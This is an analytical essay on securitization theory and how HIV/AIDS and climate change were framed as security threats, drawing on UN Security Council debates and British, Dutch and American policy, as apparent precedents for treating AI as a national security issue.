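# Climate, cyber and biodefense as precedents for treating AI as a national security issue

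## What does it mean to turn an issue into a security matter?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat and governments come to handle it with measures they could not ordinarily justify. Scholars of international relations apply the term to war and terrorism, and also to subjects that ministries of health, energy or the environment once handled. Since the end of the Cold War, officials and campaigners have presented climate change, insecure computer networks and biological attack as dangers to national security, often because they hoped the label would attract money and the attention of presidents and prime ministers. More recently, some have said the same of artificial intelligence (AI). The three older cases go back decades, long enough to assess the benefits and drawbacks of treating them as security issues.

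The idea comes from Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist who set it out in a 1989 working paper. Scholars were then arguing over whether security studies should cover only military force or also poverty, migration and the environment. According to *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, Wæver doubted the common beliefs that threats exist as security problems before anyone names them and that more security is always better. He worried that a growing list of security issues would eventually cover all of politics, and he wanted to know how an issue gets onto the list. He worked out a full answer with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the founding text of the Copenhagen School.

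### The elements of the theory

Securitization begins, in the book's account, when a *securitizing actor* declares that something faces an existential threat, meaning a threat to its survival. The actor is usually someone who already has authority, such as a minister, but can also be a lobbyist or pressure group. The *referent object* is the thing the actor says is threatened. It is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity, an animal species or the climate. The actor asks an *audience* to tolerate *extraordinary measures*, which are actions outside normal political rules, such as secrecy, emergency powers or bypassed procedures. The audience may be the public, a parliament or a circle of officials.

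Wæver borrowed the mechanism from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action rather than describe something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married. Similarly, a head of government who calls a virus a security threat is claiming a special right to act against it, whether or not the description is accurate. The size of a danger therefore does not determine whether it becomes a security issue. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks. Societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, but since September 2001 governments have responded to terrorism with wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

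Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde sorted issues by how governments treat them. Governments don't deal with non-political issues at all. They debate, fund and regulate political issues under the usual rules, and they treat securitized issues as emergencies, outside those rules. Issues can move in either direction, and Buzan and his colleagues call the return from emergency treatment to ordinary politics *desecuritization*.

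The three authors called an attempt to turn an issue into a security matter a *securitizing move*, and wrote that the issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". They set a fairly low bar for acceptance. The claim must win enough support that leaders could defend an emergency measure, even if they never take one. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, lists three conditions that the Copenhagen School thought would help a move succeed: the actor uses the familiar language of survival and urgency, the actor has authority with the audience, and the alleged threat has features that make the claim more believable.

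Stritzel also complains that a researcher often cannot tell which audience matters, or exactly when it has been persuaded. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) discusses the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Prime Minister Tony Blair won the formal consent of Parliament without winning over public opinion. Whether he had securitized the Iraqi threat depends on whose assent counts. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees, so it is still hard to say when securitization has succeeded. Rita Floyd, a security scholar, draws a more practical distinction in E-International Relations' *Interview*. She separates "merely" rhetorical securitization, in which someone names a threat and the audience agrees, from full securitization, in which somebody with power also behaves differently as a result. This distinction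 is useful because much of the historical record consists of speeches, which are easy to make.

Securitization is also distinct from *militarization*, the transfer of an issue's budget, authority or methods to armed forces. The two often occur together, but evidence of one does not establish the other. Floyd counts many states' responses to Covid-19 as full securitization, and in most of those states civilian officials imposed the lockdowns. An army can also take on civilian work without anyone declaring an emergency, as the US Army Corps of Engineers does when it builds levees and dams under ordinary appropriations.

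### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

The 1998 model fits an identifiable enemy better than a slow or diffuse hazard. Some later writers concluded that risk had become the new security, and that governments now permanently used exceptional measures against hypothetical dangers. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* responded by treating the handling of risk as a logic of its own. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) then used the distinction between threat and risk to compare Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted that framework to compare three ways of presenting an issue.

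| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers claim | Something valued faces direct harm, usually from an adversary | Certain conditions could lead to harm later | The matter can be measured, adjusted and governed |
| What they ask for | Defense against an outside danger | Better management, and more resilience in the thing at risk | The best balance with other goods |
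| What this can justify | Secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |

A minister in a low-lying country can treat flooding as a threat, a risk or an ordinary political issue. A minister who warns that a hostile state could blow up the dikes is using a threat-based framing, and may want soldiers to guard the dikes and the engineering drawings kept secret. One who says that rising seas and careless building make a disaster more likely is using a risk-based framing, and would probably ask for higher dikes and stricter planning rules. Weighing the cost of the dikes against the cost of schools is ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for similar signs in the documents they studied. They treated urgent language about an enemy as a sign of threat-based framing, and attention to underlying causes and everyday dangers, along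 with familiar kinds of regulation, as signs of risk-based framing.

Risk-based framing can be hard to distinguish from ordinary politics. Rhinard and colleagues found risk-oriented securitization that officials presented as "business as usual". The secrecy and loosened rules that worry critics of security labels come mainly with threat-based framing, so the public gives up fairly little when an official calls something a security issue and then asks for monitoring and safety margins.

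When the referent object is larger than any state, usually humanity as a whole, scholars speak of *macrosecuritization*. Buzan and Wæver developed the concept in 2009 for cases in which one overarching danger organizes many smaller securitizations. The smaller securitizations can undermine the larger one, because a government that accepts that all humanity is in danger may still respond by trying to get ahead of its rivals, which gives them less reason to cooperate. The political scientist Nathan Sears has traced the failure of several macrosecuritizations to rivalry among great powers.

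### HIV/AIDS at the Security Council

In 2000 the United States brought HIV/AIDS before the United Nations Security Council, which deals with war and peace. The securitizing actor was Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN. Vice President Al Gore presided over the Council's first discussion of the disease on 10 January, and on 17 July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308. Holbrooke and his allies named several referent objects, chiefly the stability of badly affected states and the fitness of peacekeeping forces. They argued that illness and early death would deplete governments and armies, that a generation of orphans would grow up alienated from the state, and that peacekeepers could catch the virus or spread it. The decisive audience was the Council's members.

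Scholars have widely treated the resolution as the moment when HIV/AIDS became a security issue. Peter Piot, then head of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS program, said in 2005 that the Council had "transformed how the world views AIDS". Rushton (2009) is more doubtful in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, a conference paper that draws on British diplomatic telegrams. The Russian and Chinese representatives said nothing at either meeting, and France initially opposed the idea. Britain supported the resolution in public, but four days before the vote the Foreign Office told its mission in New York that the text "does not obviously fall within the Security Council's competence". Rushton argues that members could vote yes without believing the security claim, since a permanent member would have faced serious political consequences for vetoing a resolution about such a human tragedy.

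The wording supports this reading. The broad statements about instability appear only in the preamble, which a former Foreign Office legal adviser described as a dumping ground for proposals that members will not accept in the operative paragraphs. The operative paragraphs deal with peacekeepers, and in them the Council "encourages" and "expresses concern". Negotiators removed a "decides" in the last two days of talks.

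The measures that followed were useful but modest. Most of the major peacekeeping missions gained full-time AIDS advisers, and troops received awareness cards, condoms and voluntary testing. The large funding programs had other origins. President George W. Bush's emergency plan for AIDS relief, PEPFAR, came from a government that had believed in the security link before the Council met. The Global Fund, which pays for programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, grew out of a 2001 session of the General Assembly at which delegates spoke little about security. By 2007 the Council had stopped discussing the disease. Rushton doubts that the Council's securitizing move ever succeeded, and in Floyd's terms the episode was rhetorical at most. But Rushton's argument covers only the UN, and he accepts that the security argument may have shaped policy in Washington.

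*Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (Elbe, 2006) asks whether treating the epidemic as a security issue is desirable. Elbe grants that the security label could bring awareness and resources to a neglected epidemic, but warns that it also moves the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. He also fears a "threat-defense" logic, in which governments act for their own security. They then help others only as far as national interest extends, and they have a reason to treat soldiers and elites first because those groups keep the state secure. Portraying the illness as an overwhelming threat also undoes years of work to make it seem normal.

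Elbe lists dangers that the security label could bring but does not measure how often they occurred. He concludes that securitization theory cannot resolve the dilemma but can make advocates aware of these dangers, so that those who still want to link a disease to security can do so less harmfully.

### When securitization might be justified

The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization. Wæver observed that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control of it, and he and his co-authors worried that an emergency leaves less room for dissent. Critical Legal Thinking adds the danger of a *security dilemma* between states, in which one government arms itself or takes some other precaution, its neighbors cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive and respond in kind, and everyone ends up less safe. Other scholars had reached similar conclusions about particular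 subjects. Daniel Deudney, for example, argued in 1990 against linking the environment to national security.

Critics reply that some problems are bad enough to need exceptional treatment, and climate change is their usual example. Floyd has given this position its most systematic form, with a theory that she builds on the tradition of just war. She reserves the word "securitization" mainly for cases in which officials do things that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in normal times. As Floyd explains in *Symposium introduction*, a summary of her book *The Morality of Security*, starting such a process is permissible only under five conditions:

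1. An existential threat really exists and is sufficiently probable. A sincere but mistaken belief does not count.
2. The referent object deserves protection. Human beings always do. A state, an ecosystem or a species deserves it only so far as it serves basic human needs, and a state must respect the needs of outsiders as well.
3. The actor sincerely means to protect the thing it has named.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm, and the only good that counts is the removal of the threat.
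5. Securitization has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

Three more conditions govern conduct once the process is under way:

6. The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that prompted them.
7. They are effective, do as little overall harm as possible, and hurt the referent object less than abandoning them would.
8. The people who carry them out respect a limited set of human rights.

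The last three concern the end:

9. Officials stop when they have neutralized the threat and any related new ones. If the securitization was unjust to begin with, they stop at once.
10. They preferably announce the end in public, and drop both the security language and the measures immediately.
11. They repair what they can, to keep the emergency from returning.

An actor that meets the first five conditions may securitize but has no duty to. In a later chapter, *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd adds that securitizing becomes a duty when it is also a last resort, meaning that ordinary politics has already failed.

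Floyd and the Copenhagen School disagree about the grounds for limiting securitization, but they are closer in practice than they look. She wants fewer securitizations and concedes that perhaps no real one has ever met her standard. Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to her in the same symposium, credits her with asking whether a given securitization is warranted, where critics of security policy tend to assume it is not. He doubts that officials will use the list, because people in an emergency are excited and short of time, and often deny that they are securitizing anything while they do it. He is also surprised that she does not require the audience's consent to be legitimate, since legitimacy is central to how criminologists think about police power.

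Some evidence suggests that treating an issue as a security matter can either weaken or strengthen democracy. *Transformative securitization*, a study of Danish and Norwegian responses to Covid-19, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, found that some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate. Others, especially on climate, involved the public and could improve institutions.

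### Four tests, and the trouble with cause

Floyd's fourth and fifth conditions require a forecast of benefits and harms. A forecast is no longer needed for issues that governments securitized years ago, because one can look for the effects themselves. The arguments of both camps can be reduced to four such effects.

The first test is whether new money or binding decisions followed the security framing and reached the problem itself. A case fails if leaders made speeches but budgets did not change, or if agencies only relabeled existing money. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006) judged in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* that security arguments had raised the disease to the highest levels of international politics and brought more funding. They did not quantify the increase or try to separate the effect of these arguments from that of other pressures at the time.

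The test for secrecy is whether people who need information can still get it. A case can pass even if officials withhold some information, provided that they keep the withholding narrow and someone outside can review it. It fails if classification keeps data from people who would use it to reduce harm or hold the government to account. Several armies treated their HIV figures as national security secrets, and Feldbaum and colleagues point out that this hindered prevention among soldiers and the civilians they met. The secrecy also made it easier for inaccurate estimates to stand. In 1998 UNAIDS put the rate of sexually transmitted disease in armed forces at two to five times the civilian rate, but later estimates for HIV put the rate among soldiers level with that of civilians or slightly above it. However, armies have their own reasons to hide such figures, so the Council's debate may have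 made no difference to this secrecy.

Distortion of the agenda is harder to judge because it requires a view of what the right agenda would have been. A reasonable standard is that effort should roughly follow the size and likelihood of the harm, as ranked by people who work on the problem. A case fails this standard when effort shifts toward the parts of the problem that involve an enemy or a strategic interest. AIDS killed 2.3 million people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2004. By then, security analysts were also warning of a "second wave" in Russia, India and China, which all have nuclear weapons. Feldbaum and colleagues saw a risk that this would lead to a system that ranks countries by strategic weight rather than medical need, though they did not show that money had moved.

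The fourth test is civilian control, which means that decisions are made by elected officials and by publicly accountable agencies outside the military and intelligence services. A case passes if these civilians still set the goals, control the budget and can end the measures, even if soldiers do some of the work. It fails if armed forces or intelligence services gain the final say over matters outside defense. This was Elbe's main fear for AIDS. Rushton's account shows little sign of it at the UN, where the peacekeeping department trained its own troops and UNAIDS advised national militaries.

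A case can pass one test and fail another, and no formula combines the results. If a health agency's budget triples but it loses the right to publish its data, people will disagree about whether the exchange was worth it.

Each test also raises a question of cause. Showing that a security framing brought in money means comparing what a program received with what it would have received without the framing, which nobody can observe. Suppose a program receives $1 billion a year. After a terrorist attack, ministers start to call the problem a threat to national security, and the budget rises to $4 billion. If frightened legislators would have voted for $3.5 billion after the attack whatever anyone called the problem, the framing added only $0.5 billion of the $3 billion increase. The attack caused both the security language and most of the increase, so the two would have risen together even if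 the language had no effect.

AIDS policy is an example of this problem. The Security Council adopted its AIDS resolution in July 2000, fourteen months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Feldbaum and colleagues, the human toll of AIDS in Africa had not been enough to engage Western security officials seriously before the attacks. Afterwards, the same officials worried about failed states in general because the attackers had operated from one, and AIDS became relevant to them as a possible cause of state failure. The large American AIDS program came after both the resolution and the attacks, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much was due to Holbrooke's campaign, the attacks, or the activists and doctors who had been demanding treatment on grounds of human rights and development.

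Describing an issue as a security matter can also be a result of funding rather than its cause. Once a government has money to spend on security, agencies and researchers have a strong incentive to describe their work in those terms.

These difficulties make the effect of a framing hard to establish, but some kinds of evidence help. If leaders used security language for years before any shock and budgets did not move, the language alone probably had little effect. Researchers can also compare two countries that suffered the same shock but described it differently. Records of debates and negotiations can show whether the people who approved the money cited security or had other reasons, as Rushton's telegrams do for one vote in New York. It is often easier to explain where money went than how much was spent. For example, an attack may explain the size of a new budget, while the decision to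 treat the problem as a threat from an enemy explains which agency received the money and what that agency was allowed to keep secret.

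## Did calling climate change a security threat bring action?

In 1990 the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that national security was a poor model for environmental problems, and that borrowing its language could harm the environmental movement. He was answering several writers who wanted a wider definition of security. The best known was Jessica Tuchman Mathews, who had worked on the White House's National Security Council. According to *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Mathews described how deforestation led to failing farms and then to economic and political instability. She also compared climate change to the arrival of a new great power. By 1991, when Deudney published a shorter version of his case, the wider definition had begun to influence federal spending. Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal by Senator Sam Nunn to use military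 facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

Deudney began with four differences between organized violence and environmental damage. First, disease, accidents and old age constantly kill people but are not security threats, and that term becomes useless if it covers everything that reduces human well-being. Second, environmental damage has little to do with nations, since many problems cross borders and the people who cause the harm often live in the same country as those who suffer it. Third, violence is deliberate, while pollution is mostly a side effect of other activities. Fourth, the two problems need different organizations. Armies are secretive, centralized and hierarchical, and they rely on expensive, specialized equipment. Repairing the environment means changing how people build houses, farm, treat waste and plan land, so almost everyone has to take part.

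Deudney doubted that the urgency that comes with the word "security" would last. People expect a crisis to end, he wrote, and "a cycle of arousal and somnolence" was unlikely to produce permanent habits. He thought emergency programs were often bad, like the American synthetic fuels program after the 1970s energy crisis. He also thought that national feeling depends on having an outsider to oppose. Americans who saw pollution as a national threat might worry more about forests in Brazil than about their own, which would make international agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a government might use a neighbor's pollution to justify intervention.

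He thought that wars over the environment were unlikely in any case. It was cheaper for states to buy resources than to conquer them. Countries that shared a river had reason to cooperate, because each could destroy the other's dams. Force would also be useless against the worst polluters, because any country industrialized enough to pollute that much was a poor target for military pressure.

Later events can test much of Deudney's argument. If he was right, attention would rise and then fade, governments would blame one another, and military institutions could do little about the causes of the problem. CNAS replied in 2009 that he had exaggerated the danger of intervention, since the Iraq war had turned the public against preventive wars, and that modern industry could not easily replace some scarce minerals. It added that the Pentagon's growing interest in the environment showed that Mathews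 had won the argument. That interest does show that the security label had spread, but Deudney's objection was that the label would do little good once it spread.

### The Security Council from 2007 to 2021

Britain took the security argument to the UN Security Council on 17 April 2007, while it held the Council's presidency. Foreign Secretary Margaret Beckett chaired the Council's first debate on climate change, and more than 50 delegations spoke. Beckett warned of unprecedented migration and of competition for food, water and energy, according to the United Nations' summary, *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). She said the issue was not narrow national security but "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world". Because she named a referent object larger than any state, her speech was an attempt at macrosecuritization.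 But Britain asked the Council for almost nothing. Its ambassador had told reporters that he planned neither a statement nor a resolution and that holding the meeting was important in itself, Inter Press Service reported.

Developing countries objected before the Security Council's debate on climate change began. In their *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007), the Group of 77 and China complained of the Council's "ever-increasing encroachment" on other parts of the UN. Climate change was already covered by the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Kyoto Protocol, under which rich countries had promised to cut emissions. Neither agreement gave the Council any role. The group told developed countries to keep those promises and hoped that the debate would not set a precedent.

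The choice of forum mattered a great deal to these governments. Nearly every country takes part in talks under the Framework Convention, and decisions require consensus. The treaty recognizes "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that rich countries, which have emitted the most, should do more. The Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. China, one of the five, told the 2007 meeting that the Council lacked the "professional competence" and the broad participation needed to handle the subject.

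The small island states did not share these worries, although most of them belonged to the Group of 77. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change threatened them no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations. It wanted the Council to keep the subject under continuous review, but not to negotiate on emissions.

Germany convened a second debate in July 2011. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Climate Change* (2017) describes members still negotiating a text during the speeches. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called their failure to agree "pathetic". By the end of the day they had settled on a presidential statement, which needs the consent of every member but obliges no country to act. The statement called the Framework Convention the key instrument for dealing with climate change. It expressed concern that the effects of warming might,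 in the long run, aggravate existing threats to peace, and it noted that the Secretary-General's reports should cover those effects where they were driving a conflict. President Marcus Stephen of Nauru said he understood the objections about encroachment, but "we are more concerned about the physical encroachment of the rising seas". He proposed a special representative on climate and security and a review of whether the UN could cope with the effects, but six years later the Council had done neither.

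After that, supporters avoided formal debates on climate alone for several years. They held informal sessions or raised the subject in debates about water and small islands. In a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad Basin, the Council recognized climate change as one of several factors harming stability there. Debates on climate itself resumed in 2018.

India's ambassador, Syed Akbaruddin, made the fullest case against calling climate change a security threat at a UN Security Council meeting in January 2019. According to the Council's record, he granted that a security label often brings attention and resources, and that rising seas can threaten a state's existence without any violence. But he argued that the label would lead states to compete when they needed to cooperate, and would produce military answers to problems that were not military. "In short, it brings the wrong actors to the table",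 he said. He asked whether the Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force, would punish countries that missed their targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement, or force rich countries to deliver the climate finance they had promised. Finally, he objected to moving decisions from a body that includes all states to one that does not represent them.

Akbaruddin's first point is close to Deudney's argument. His second was a valid objection to the British and German position, because neither government had said what the Council could do about emissions that the treaty talks could not. India also had an interest in keeping the issue in the talks, where it has a strong voice, rather than in the Council, where it has no veto.

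The most ambitious attempt failed on 13 December 2021, when Russia vetoed a resolution proposed by Ireland and Niger. The resolution would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related risk a central part of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. Twelve members voted in favor, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021) confirms that the draft had 113 co-sponsors, well over half of the UN's members.

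Russia's ambassador described the draft as a Western imposition, though that list and Niger's part in writing it suggested otherwise. But distrust of rich countries was real, even among governments that voted yes. A month earlier, the money offered at the Glasgow climate summit had disappointed developing countries. India said the draft's supporters wanted to evade their responsibilities in the proper forum, where they owed $1 trillion in climate finance. China warned against the "securitization" of climate issues, using the scholars' own word, and said the resolution could give developed countries new excuses. Kenya supported the draft but declined to co-sponsor it. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, said some of the draft's keenest supporters had helped to weaken commitments in Glasgow, and asked what had changed for them since. According to the International Crisis Group, France held back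 because it feared that a Russian veto would hinder further progress on the subject.

It is unclear how much difference the veto made. The draft would not have required any country to burn less coal, and Ireland called its own proposal "a modest step". The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI judged that the draft's main purpose was symbolic, to give climate a fixed place on the Council's agenda, as an earlier resolution had done for women, peace and security.

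### Why officials chose security language

The British officials behind the 2007 debate wanted a climate treaty and used the security argument to build support for one. The Foreign Office had the job of winning support for an agreement to follow the Kyoto Protocol, which governments hoped to conclude at Copenhagen in December 2009. *Securitisation of Climate Change* (Warner and Boas, 2017) quotes several of the people involved. John Ashton, the ministry's special representative on climate change from 2006 to 2012, believed that diplomats could not change a government's view of the problem inside the treaty talks and first had to change the politics in its capital. He proposed stressing the economic cost of inaction, the business opportunities in clean energy, and the dangers to security. He said that "the security constituency is always a powerful one" and that governments were more likely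 to act if it became agitated. Another official found migration a useful theme because voters in other countries cared about it.

In 2009 the ministry set up a Climate Security Team. It also joined the defense and energy ministries in creating the post of Climate and Energy Security Envoy, whose main task was to persuade military officers in Britain and abroad to support a global climate deal. The officers would lend their authority to the cause while civilians kept control of policy.

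The campaign won over some governments. Germany took up the argument, as its 2011 debate showed, and small island states had already been using it since the 1990s. But Britain mainly wanted to persuade the United States and the large emerging economies, and the emerging economies rejected the argument. Support in Britain was also short-lived. The coalition government that took office in 2010 gave climate diplomacy a lower priority, and its security and defense strategies mentioned a multilateral emissions deal only once. The Climate Security Team changed its name in September 2012, and the envoy's post ended that year.

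Warner and Boas compare this with an effort aimed at a domestic audience. More than half of the Netherlands is prone to flooding, and a storm surge in 1953 killed over 1,800 people. By the early 2000s, Dutch water engineers felt that the memory was fading and that flood safety was losing political priority. The government appointed an advisory body, the Delta Commission, chaired by former agriculture minister Cees Veerman and named after the commission that had planned the country's defenses after 1953. It presented its report on national television in September 2008, in language that described water as an enemy. The report used only an extreme scenario for sea-level rise, based on 6°C of warming by 2100, and proposed only one response, which was to spend about €1 billion a year on coastal and river defenses for the next century.

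Parliament and the press welcomed the report at first, but scientists then complained that the commission had exaggerated the numbers and hidden the uncertainties. Wilco Hazeleger, whose meteorological institute had advised on the scenarios, considered the extreme one as unlikely as no change at all. Engineers in Delft complained that money meant for safety was paying for nature restoration. They argued that stronger dikes would have cost €700 million, while the government was spending €2.4 billion to give rivers more room. The financial crisis struck three months after the report came out. The next government depended on a populist party that rejected climate policy, and removed the words "climate change" from policy documents in exchange for its support. A later coalition restored some climate policy but deferred the promised budgets and reduced the powers of the Delta Commissioner, the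 official in charge of the program. Yet much of the plan survived, and officials carried it out with little publicity and no talk of emergency.

Neither Britain nor the Netherlands adopted exceptional measures. Warner and Boas (2019), in *Securitization of climate change*, attribute this to the purpose of the campaigns, in which officials used alarming language to promote fairly mundane policies. The Foreign Office wanted emissions cuts through markets and new technology, and the Delta Commission wanted steady funding for dikes. Neither asked for emergency powers. They needed their audiences only to approve a treaty or a budget, so the absence of exceptional measures does not show that the campaigns failed.

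The two authors also argue that dramatic language backfired because audiences saw that officials were using it for effect. The Dutch evidence supports them fairly well, since the critics attacked the exaggeration directly. The British evidence is weaker, because India and Brazil preferred a forum in which they had a vote and would probably have opposed a Council role however calmly Britain had argued for it. The financial crisis and the changes of government would also have hurt both campaigns, whatever language officials had used. The comparison cannot show whether ordinary citizens respond to such language, but researchers have tested that separately with survey experiments.

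Still, the difference between the two outcomes fits Deudney's account. The Dutch commission addressed a national audience that remembered a past disaster, and its country's engineers could solve the problem even if neighboring countries did nothing. The British had none of these advantages, and the emissions cuts they sought needed the cooperation of the countries that felt accused.

### The Council takes up climate work

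Deudney and Akbaruddin both feared that security institutions would impose their own methods on climate policy. On a rival reading of the Council's debates, climate policy has mostly influenced security institutions instead. The German political scientist Angela Oels and others call this *climatization*, meaning that people come to see problems in another field as climate problems, and the experts and methods of climate policy enter that field.

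In the UN Security Council's debates on climate change, governments asked for climate data, early-warning systems and risk assessments, and almost none asked for troops. Indonesia came closest in 2019, when it suggested training peacekeepers for "climate peace missions". The UN Environment Programme addressed the Council for the first time in 2011, and the World Meteorological Organization did so in 2019. In 2018 the UN set up the Climate Security Mechanism, a small unit run jointly by its political, development and environment staff, to supply the Council with assessments. Climate also became a way for countries to win a seat on the Council. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the smallest state ever elected, credited its election to its views on climate change.

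Climatization explains why governments kept returning to the UN Security Council even though it kept refusing them. Some gained prestige from trying, and others wanted another venue when the treaty talks stalled, as they had before the debates of 2007 and 2011. Climatization also describes the work of UN staff better than the language of emergency does. By January 2026, climate figured in the work of 11 UN missions, although the Council had never given the subject a formal mandate of its own, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026).

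However, a climate adviser in a peacekeeping mission does not necessarily make anyone safer, and the debates are not evidence of what such advisers achieved. Talk of climate and security has kept growing. The Climate Security Mechanism's *CSM 2025 progress report* (2026) reports that in the UN General Assembly's 2025 debate, more than 60 heads of state and government mentioned insecurity, instability or displacement driven by climate, and over 40 called climate change an existential threat. Anyone presenting climate change as a security threat could hardly hope for wider acceptance, yet that acceptance produced no Security Council resolution on the subject.

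### The threat multiplier in Washington

The United States, with the largest armed forces, went further than Britain in building climate into military planning. President Bill Clinton's administration opened an office for "environmental security" in the Pentagon and a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council, according to the Wilson Center. In April 2007, the month of the first UN debate, a group of retired American generals and admirals called climate change a *threat multiplier*, a phrase that has lasted. They meant that it makes existing dangers worse, especially in places that are already poor, badly governed or short of water. Norway's representative made the same point at the Security Council in 2019, saying that climate change is seldom a direct cause of conflict but multiplies other threats, according to the UN's summary.

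The label appealed to soldiers because it did not imply that carbon dioxide was an enemy. Despite the word "threat", it presents climate change more as a risk, to which the natural response is preparation. The armed forces had practical reasons to prepare. Storms and rising seas endanger coastal bases, melting ice opens Arctic waters to shipping and rival navies, and natural disasters bring requests for troops. The Pentagon's main strategy review discussed climate change in 2010, and the department published plans for adapting to it in 2014 and 2021. Presidents used stronger words. Barack Obama called climate change "an immediate risk to our national security" in 2015.

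Congress was much slower to act on emissions. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped them, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022, and its sponsors named it the Inflation Reduction Act. The titles are weak evidence of why legislators voted as they did, but nothing in this history suggests that the generals' argument was decisive.

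The Trump administration then undid much of the planning in 2025. In March the Pentagon cancelled 91 studies on climate change and other topics, such as migration, and said this would save more than $30 million in the first year. That month the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment, although earlier editions had covered it, including those of President Trump's first term. The United States also changed its position in the Security Council. It had voted for the 2021 draft and blamed Russia for blocking it. According to the United Nations' summary, *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*, the US representative wanted the Council to go "back to basics" at a meeting in November 2025. At the same meeting, Russia repeated its old objections and China accepted discussion case by case.

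Advocates had hoped that including climate work in military planning would protect it from changes of government, since defense is usually safer from cuts than environmental policy. It did not, because the same civilians control both. The Copenhagen School prefers a desecuritization that returns an issue to ordinary politics, but the administration dropped the security language while it was also withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, so climate change lost its place in ordinary politics as well.

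### Emissions policy and military adaptation

The first of the four tests, on resources and action, gives different results for the two kinds of policy. Military adaptation received studies, plans, staff and some money, which helped bases and troops cope with the effects of warming but did nothing about its causes.

It is hard to find a binding decision on emissions that followed from the security framing. Scientists were already using security language in 1988, when they warned that the consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war". Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, dates the subject's rise up the international agenda to the years from 1979 to 1988, so this warning came at the end of that rise and could not have started it. The Copenhagen summit, which the British campaign had aimed to influence, ended without a binding treaty. The Paris Agreement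 came in 2015 from the Framework Convention, the forum that the objectors had defended. Security arguments may have made some leaders more willing to sign it, but leaders faced other pressures too, and no one has separated their effects.

Ozone policy shows that governments can act fast on a global environmental danger without calling it a matter of security. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty worked quickly. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports that the political scientist Marc Levy suggested the American response was so effective partly because people saw ozone loss as a "public health and chemical hazard problem" and not as a security threat. He thought a security alarm might have drawn attention to the cost of acting as well as to the danger. The comparison with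 climate change is loose, because a few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals and could replace them, while fossil fuels are used throughout the economy.

Critics expected that calling climate change a security threat would shift money and attention from emissions to conflict and border control. The speeches did dwell on migration and war, and British officials admitted that they chose migration for its effect on voters. But little climate finance went to countries in severe conflict. People there received $2 each between 2014 and 2021, compared with $162 in more stable countries, the head of the UN Environment Programme told the Council in November 2025. If donors had believed that climate change would cause wars in fragile states, they would have had a strong reason to spend more there. Donors often avoid war zones because projects fail in them, so the gap doesn't prove that they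 disbelieved the warnings, but it does show that the warnings had little effect on where they spent money.

The security framing did distort diplomacy, however. Governments spent years arguing in the Council over which body should discuss climate change, and the debates gave those that already distrusted one another a further grievance. Deudney had predicted that security thinking would make countries resent each other's pollution, but the resentment was mostly about money, responsibility and votes.

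Civilians kept control of climate policy throughout. In Britain the Foreign Office ran the campaign and the military supported it. In the Netherlands civilian commissioners wrote the plan, and politicians later cut its budget. The American military planned for floods on its own bases but did not set emissions limits for power stations or cars. No government invaded another over its forests or coal, so Deudney's most extreme fear did not come true. His point about institutions helps to explain why, because armies had nothing to offer on emissions and therefore little to take over.

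### Britain tries again in 2026

Secrecy was not much of a problem for most of this history, because climate science remained public. Akbaruddin complained in 2019 that the Council made its decisions in secret, but his objection applied to its work on every subject. Britain provided a clearer case in January 2026, when the government released a report it had delayed, reportedly with redactions. In it, intelligence analysts assessed how the collapse of major ecosystems would affect the country's security, including its food supply.

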